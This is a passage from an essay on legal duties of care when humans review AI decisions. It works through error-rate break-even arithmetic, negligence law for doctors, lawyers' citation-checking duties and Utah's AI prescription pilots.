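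One reply to Green is that human discretion sometimes prevents harm. In Dane County, the judge made fewer unnecessary demands for cash than the tool would have alone. This is a good argument against letting the tool decide, but it doesn't justify buying the tool, since the judge did just as well without it. Under Green's proposal, the question of whether the tool improved the judge's decisions would have come first.

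Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. Other reasons include treating the affected person with dignity and giving them someone who can justify the decision. The paper recommends that lawmakers say which role the reviewer should play and design the rules around it. An applicant may reasonably want to talk to a human even if the human is no better than the software at spotting mistakes. But an organisation that employs a reviewer to give applicants someone to talk to shouldn't tell a court that the same person was its safeguard against error.

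In a 2024 paper, Sarah Sterz and colleagues tried to specify when human oversight can be effective. According to Faas and colleagues' summary, the reviewer must understand the situation well enough to see what is going wrong and must be able to change the outcome, and a choice the reviewer cannot exercise in practice should not satisfy the AI Act. Requiring these conditions seems a better response to the evidence than abandoning oversight, because reviewers' performance varies greatly with their experience, the task and how they receive the advice.

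Green is still right to demand evidence, despite these replies. If some forms of review work and others don't, an organisation should be able to show that the form it uses works. This is harder for a small council than for a national agency, and public approval of every scoring tool would be slow. But a council could at least test its own staff on a few dozen old cases with known errors before telling residents that a human checks every decision.

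## What care can require when the machine is more accurate than its reviewer

A council that tests its staff on old cases should count the system's correct answers that they change, as well as the errors they catch. As the system improves, staff have fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to change by mistake. A reviewer who used to improve decisions can therefore start making them worse without becoming any less careful, and lawyers disagree about what the duty of care should then require.

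### When review adds errors

Let e be the system's error rate, d the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. The error rate after review is

(1 − d) × e + f × (1 − e)

This is lower than e only if

d × e > f × (1 − e)

In other words, the reviewer has to correct more errors than they introduce. Suppose that a reviewer corrects 60 per cent of the system's errors and wrongly overrides 2 per cent of its correct outputs. In 1,000 cases, the results are roughly:

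| | System wrong 5% of the time | System wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 50 | 10 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 30 | 6 |
| Errors the reviewer introduces | 19 | 20 |
| Errors after review | 39 | 24 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both columns. With these values of d and f, review stops helping once the system's error rate falls below about 3.2 per cent, which is f / (d + f). When the system is wrong only 1 per cent of the time, even a reviewer who catches every error does more harm than good if they override more than about 1 per cent of its correct outputs.

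These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that every case has one right answer and one wrong one, so that overriding an error always fixes it, but an oncologist who rejects a wrong dose may choose another wrong dose. It also assumes that d and f stay the same as the system improves. The errors of a better system may be harder to spot, and people who rarely see an error may stop looking for one. Reviewers may also learn to override less often, which would reduce f.

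A reviewer who is less accurate than the system can still be useful if they notice different things. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) cites a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups combining humans and AI were more accurate than either alone, because the humans and the AI made different mistakes. But *Human Review as the AI Bottleneck* (Fuqua, 2026) describes a Yale trial with more than 500 professionals in which reviewers often edited a strong model's work back towards average. Both results could be right, because combining several opinions is a different procedure from giving one person the final decision.

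Some errors also do more harm than others. In the right-hand column, the reviewer introduces about 3.3 errors for each one they correct, so review is still worthwhile if a corrected error matters more than 3.3 times as much as a new one. That is quite likely for repeat prescriptions, where wrongly blocking a renewal may delay the patient's medication by a day and wrongly approving one may put them in hospital. Agreeing on a ratio is much harder for bail, where one mistake jails somebody unnecessarily and the other may lead to a crime.

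The average can also hide a group for whom the system works badly. Suppose 8 of the 10 errors in the right-hand column affect 50 patients with a rare condition. The system's error rate is then 16 per cent for those patients and about 0.2 per cent for everyone else. If the reviewer checked only those 50, total errors would fall from 10 to about 6, whereas checking everyone would raise them to 24. But the hospital can identify which patients' cases to send to a reviewer only if it has measured the system's errors separately for different groups.

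### Is it negligent to disagree with a better system?

Berz, a legal scholar at Oxford, argues that a doctor is not negligent merely for declining to defer to a statistically better system. The article concerns English law, under which a doctor generally meets the standard of care by following a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, provided the practice is logically defensible.

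One of the article's reasons is that a system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor, or do so for a particular patient. Another is that doctors often lack the information to judge when a system is likely to fail, and the law should not require them to follow advice they cannot assess. Berz also worries that a rule based on average accuracy would benefit most patients at the expense of those underrepresented in the training data, such as racial minorities and people with rare conditions.

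Berz accepts that something close to a duty to follow AI could arise if

- regulators have approved the system,
- a body such as NICE, which issues clinical guidance to England's National Health Service, has endorsed it,
- it is suitable for the patient, and
- the doctor can understand in clinical terms why it made the recommendation.

A doctor who departed from the recommendation would then need a reason based on evidence, not just unease. For example, the patient might be unlike those the system was designed for. A doctor who followed an endorsed system would normally have acted reasonably, but might still be negligent if other test results contradicted it. If a mistake could be serious and the doctor could not tell why the system produced its output, the doctor might have to investigate further.

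The condition that doctors must understand the recommendation seems the most questionable. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that they work. Berz replies that drug trials must meet clear standards and that AI testing does not yet offer the same assurance. That is a good reason to demand better trials, but it doesn't show that a doctor needs an explanation of each output. Explanations can even make people trust a wrong answer more. A doctor would probably learn more from the system's error rate for similar patients.

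The argument about minorities is stronger. If doctors had to defer to the system in the example above, they would have to accept a 16 per cent error rate for patients with the rare condition, even if they could do better themselves. But the same argument supports deference if the system is also better than doctors at treating that group.

Berz's emphasis on reasons suggests a narrower way to review. Suppose that a doctor overrides the system only when they know a specific fact that it lacked, such as an allergy missing from the patient's record. They correct 20 per cent of its errors and wrongly override 0.1 per cent of its correct outputs. If the system is wrong 1 per cent of the time, errors fall from 10 to about 9 per 1,000. This doctor does far better than the one who catches 60 per cent of the errors.

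A doctor's policy of deferring to a more accurate machine may be hard to defend in court. Any patient for whom the doctor missed a machine error could say that a fresh look at the case would have revealed it, and some would be right. The patients who were spared a mistaken override wouldn't be in court, and probably wouldn't know that the policy had helped them.

### The tugs without radios

Others expect the standard of care to move towards using AI and following its advice. Michael Froomkin and colleagues predicted in 2019 that malpractice law would eventually require using demonstrably superior machines in some areas of diagnosis. The classic authority for requiring a new technology is the tugboat case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932).

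In March 1928 the T.J. Hooper and another tug were towing coal barges from Virginia towards New York when a gale sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so the captains missed forecasts that led other tugs to take shelter. Tug owners did not generally supply radios at the time. Learned Hand, the judge who later wrote the B < P × L formula, still held the tugs liable, because a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

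A hospital that refuses to buy a cheap and proven diagnostic system is in a similar position to the tug owners. However, American malpractice courts usually let doctors' own practice set the standard, so Hand's reasoning has less force in medicine. One exception is *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which the Washington Supreme Court held eye doctors negligent for not giving a young patient a simple glaucoma test, although their profession did not routinely test people under 40.

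*The T.J. Hooper* also gives much stronger support to a duty to consult a machine than to a duty to obey one. With a radio, the captains would have learned that a storm was coming, but they would still have had to decide whether to carry on. A doctor who consults a system and rejects its recommendation for a considered reason has not ignored an available device, even if the doctor turns out to be wrong.

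In Physicians Practice's *Tech at warp speed* (2026), the law professor David Simon says he thinks a doctor who doesn't use AI will be in breach only once enough colleagues in the same field use it, and that this will happen in some subspecialties before others. On this view courts follow the profession's practice, whereas Hand was willing to require more of tug owners than was customary among them.

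Berz also expects professional standards to change as systems improve and doctors adopt them. The remaining disagreement is whether a court could require doctors to use AI because it is more accurate, or must wait until a medical body or the profession has accepted it. Waiting protects patients from systems that performed well only in the developer's tests. But if the system is better, some patients will suffer avoidable harm in the meantime and will struggle to win compensation.

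### Taking the human out

In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) proposes a right to demand AI, and a duty to use it, where it outperforms people. Lobel also argues that in some circumstances the law should "prohibit human intervention as a matter of fairness, welfare, and justice".

Lobel thinks lawmakers apply a double standard because they examine AI's failures without comparing them with human failures. People's reasoning can be opaque too, and their mistakes may be harder to trace. Lobel wants lawmakers to compare people and machines on accuracy, cost of access, explainability, detection of failures, capacity to improve, and liability. Legislators are mostly moving in the opposite direction. Khan describes a surge since 2025 in American bills on technology and work, including many that require a human in the process.

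One of Lobel's examples is aviation, where aircraft may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and they use autopilot. Another is self-driving trucks. California's governor vetoed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a human safety operator on board, and Lobel agreed with the 2023 veto partly because a human override could make the trucks less safe.

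The break-even calculation supports this in some cases. In the right-hand column of the table, removing the reviewer would prevent about 14 errors per 1,000 cases. Crootof and colleagues use the term "MABA-MABA trap" for policymakers' habit of responding to an algorithm's weaknesses by adding a human to the process. The name comes from old lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at".

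To justify removing a reviewer, one has to show that the machine alone does better than both the human alone and the two together. The aviation example doesn't show this, because pilots stay in the cockpit and can take over if the autopilot fails. Bail is a counterexample for now. In Dane County, following the tool alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge's decisions did, so the tool would not qualify under Lobel's own test.

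Review on request could be a useful compromise. Suppose the system is wrong about 10 people in 1,000, and 5 of them complain, along with 20 of the people it got right. A reviewer with the same skill as before looks only at those 25 complaints. On average, the reviewer corrects 3 errors and introduces 0.4, so the total falls from 10 to about 7. The reviewer does better than in the table because one in five of the complaints is justified, whereas the system is wrong in only one in 100 of all cases.

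This is a point in favour of the UK's approach of letting companies automate many decisions openly if they offer human intervention afterwards. But that intervention depends on people knowing that something may be wrong. A rejected loan applicant can complain the same day, but a patient with an undetected brain bleed doesn't know there is anything to complain about.

### Moving the duty to the institution

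Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure and so shields the technological system, which is an argument for looking beyond the reviewer. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested that it had closed, because the light showed only whether the signal to close had been sent. The operators made serious mistakes, and at first much of the blame fell on them, although other people had designed the misleading panel.

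Physicians Practice reports a similar concern that clinicians may become "liability sinks" for AI they did not build and can't control. Sara Gerke, one of the scholars behind the follow-or-reject grid, says that American law adds to the problem through the learned intermediary doctrine. Under this doctrine, a medical device manufacturer can usually satisfy its duty to warn by informing the doctor, who must then interpret the information for the patient. Tschider argues in *Humans Outside the Loop* that the people who design, test and manage AI have a great deal of control over it, but that the law offers few remedies when their product is unsafe.

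Employers are already liable for their staff's negligence, but to win on that basis a claimant has to show that the reviewer was careless. If the employer also has its own duty to choose, test and monitor the system, a claimant can win even if the reviewer did everything a reasonable person could have done in the time available.

The institution is also the only party that can do the break-even calculation. A radiologist sees one scan at a time and may never learn which overrides were mistakes, while a hospital can follow up thousands of cases, estimate e, d and f, and use them to decide which scans need a second look. A hospital that required its radiologists to review everything without ever checking whether this helped would be a better target for a lawsuit than the radiologist who followed the policy.

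Evidence could be a problem because the hospital would hold most of it. Berz suggests that English courts could draw inferences against an institution that fails to keep records it should have kept. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), the court judged a worker's evidence more favourably because the employer had not taken noise measurements that the law required. A court might treat a hospital that deleted an AI system's outputs in the same way.

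Shifting the whole duty to the institution would go too far, since some reviewers control the check. Ryan Kilmer, the Kentucky detective, allegedly chose not to verify the face match and wrote the warrant application that concealed it. Osorio might also get nothing from the city, since its policy was against relying on a match alone. It seems better to give the institution a duty as well and keep the reviewer liable for ignoring what they noticed or failing to check what they easily could have.

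### Why lawyers can check every citation

Courts already hold lawyers to a strict duty to check what chatbots produce, and it works fairly well. Chatbots sometimes invent legal precedents, and lawyers have put them into court filings. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in a Massachusetts insurance dispute after the lawyer relied on "inaccurate and fictitious" citations and holdings in three filings. The lawyer also had to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's legal costs.

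In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that, after an inquiry reasonable in the circumstances, they believe its legal arguments have a proper basis. The rule predates chatbots by decades. A lawyer can't satisfy it by saying that the software is usually right, because looking up a case in a legal database takes only a minute or two.

Suppose that looking up citations catches 99 per cent of the false ones and leads the lawyer to reject one genuine citation in 1,000. Checking then reduces errors as long as more than about one in 1,000 of the chatbot's citations is false. Wrongly rejecting a citation also does little damage, because the lawyer can usually cite another case. The check is so reliable because the database is independent evidence of whether a case exists, so the lawyer doesn't have to be cleverer than the chatbot.

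Confirming that a real case supports the argument takes longer than confirming that the case exists, because somebody has to read it, and lawyers can reasonably disagree about what it means. Still, a reader can usually spot a holding the chatbot made up. A radiologist has no comparable database to show whether a faint mark is a bleed, and a recruiter can't look up who would have been good at the job. A strict duty makes sense for the parts of their work that can be checked like citations, such as whether the scan belongs to the right patient, but much less sense as a duty to reach the right answer independently every time.

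### From approval to sampling in Utah

Utah is testing what happens when doctors stop approving every case. Since January 2026, residents have been able to renew prescriptions for about 190 medicines, including drugs for diabetes and blood pressure, through Doctronic, an AI service that charges $4. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) says that under the pilot's design, doctors check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the prescription goes out and the next 1,000 afterwards. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* instead says that doctors move from checking the first 250 to checking a random sample of about 10 per cent.

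Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months, when a doctor still had to authorise every renewal. Out of every 100 renewals the AI recommended, the first doctor agreed with 91 and asked for more information about 9. A second doctor reviewed those 9 and found about 6 appropriate. If the second doctors were right, about two-thirds of the first doctors' objections were unnecessary.

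That could be worthwhile, because an unnecessary question usually takes only the patient's time. But the figures don't show how many bad recommendations the first doctors accepted, so nobody can calculate d from them. The second doctors could also have been wrong, and all of them were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since started an independent review. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents.

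Many doctors are still uneasy. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reports that 11 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for the programme to stop, citing side effects and drug interactions. The board's head said they had learned of the pilot from the news. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania does not oppose AI prescribing, but thinks it should meet rigorous standards like those for human doctors.

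A second pilot, which Nolla Health announced in October 2026, lets an AI issue first prescriptions for acne creams and other topical treatments. According to Leib (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, it has three stages:

- For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it.
- For up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
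- After that, a doctor reviews a 10 per cent sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot with one doctor in the first stage, daily reviews in the second, and weekly samples in the third.

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs the state's written approval, no serious adverse events and 95 per cent agreement with doctors. The agreement target is a poor fit for a system that might be better than its reviewers. If doctors independently chose the wrong treatment in 8 per cent of cases, a perfect system would agree with them only 92 per cent of the time and would fail. If the doctors see the AI's choice first, a mediocre system might pass because of automation bias. The adverse-event target is also weak. If treatment seriously harmed one patient in 100, there would still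 be about a 37 per cent chance of seeing no serious harm among the first 100 patients, which is tolerable for acne cream but would not be for heart drugs.

When a doctor reviews only a sample of the AI's prescriptions, their job is to notice if the system has got worse and have it stopped, since they can no longer protect each patient. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and 10 are wrong. A 10 per cent sample would contain one error on average, and none in about a third of months. If the number of errors jumped to 50, the sample would almost certainly include some.

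The doctor also can't have been careless about a prescription they had no duty to review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) deals with this by making Nolla fully responsible for monitoring and barring its terms of service from excluding its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. Doctronic's position is less clear. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic if the company keeps to its contract. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford finds the contract unclear on whether Doctronic is accountable when an error injures a patient.

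Utah can waive only its own rules. Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot raises questions under federal law, including whether the software is a medical device that needed the FDA's permission. A patient harmed by one of these systems could still sue, but might have no doctor's decision to criticise, so they would probably have to show that the software was defective or that the company had monitored it badly.
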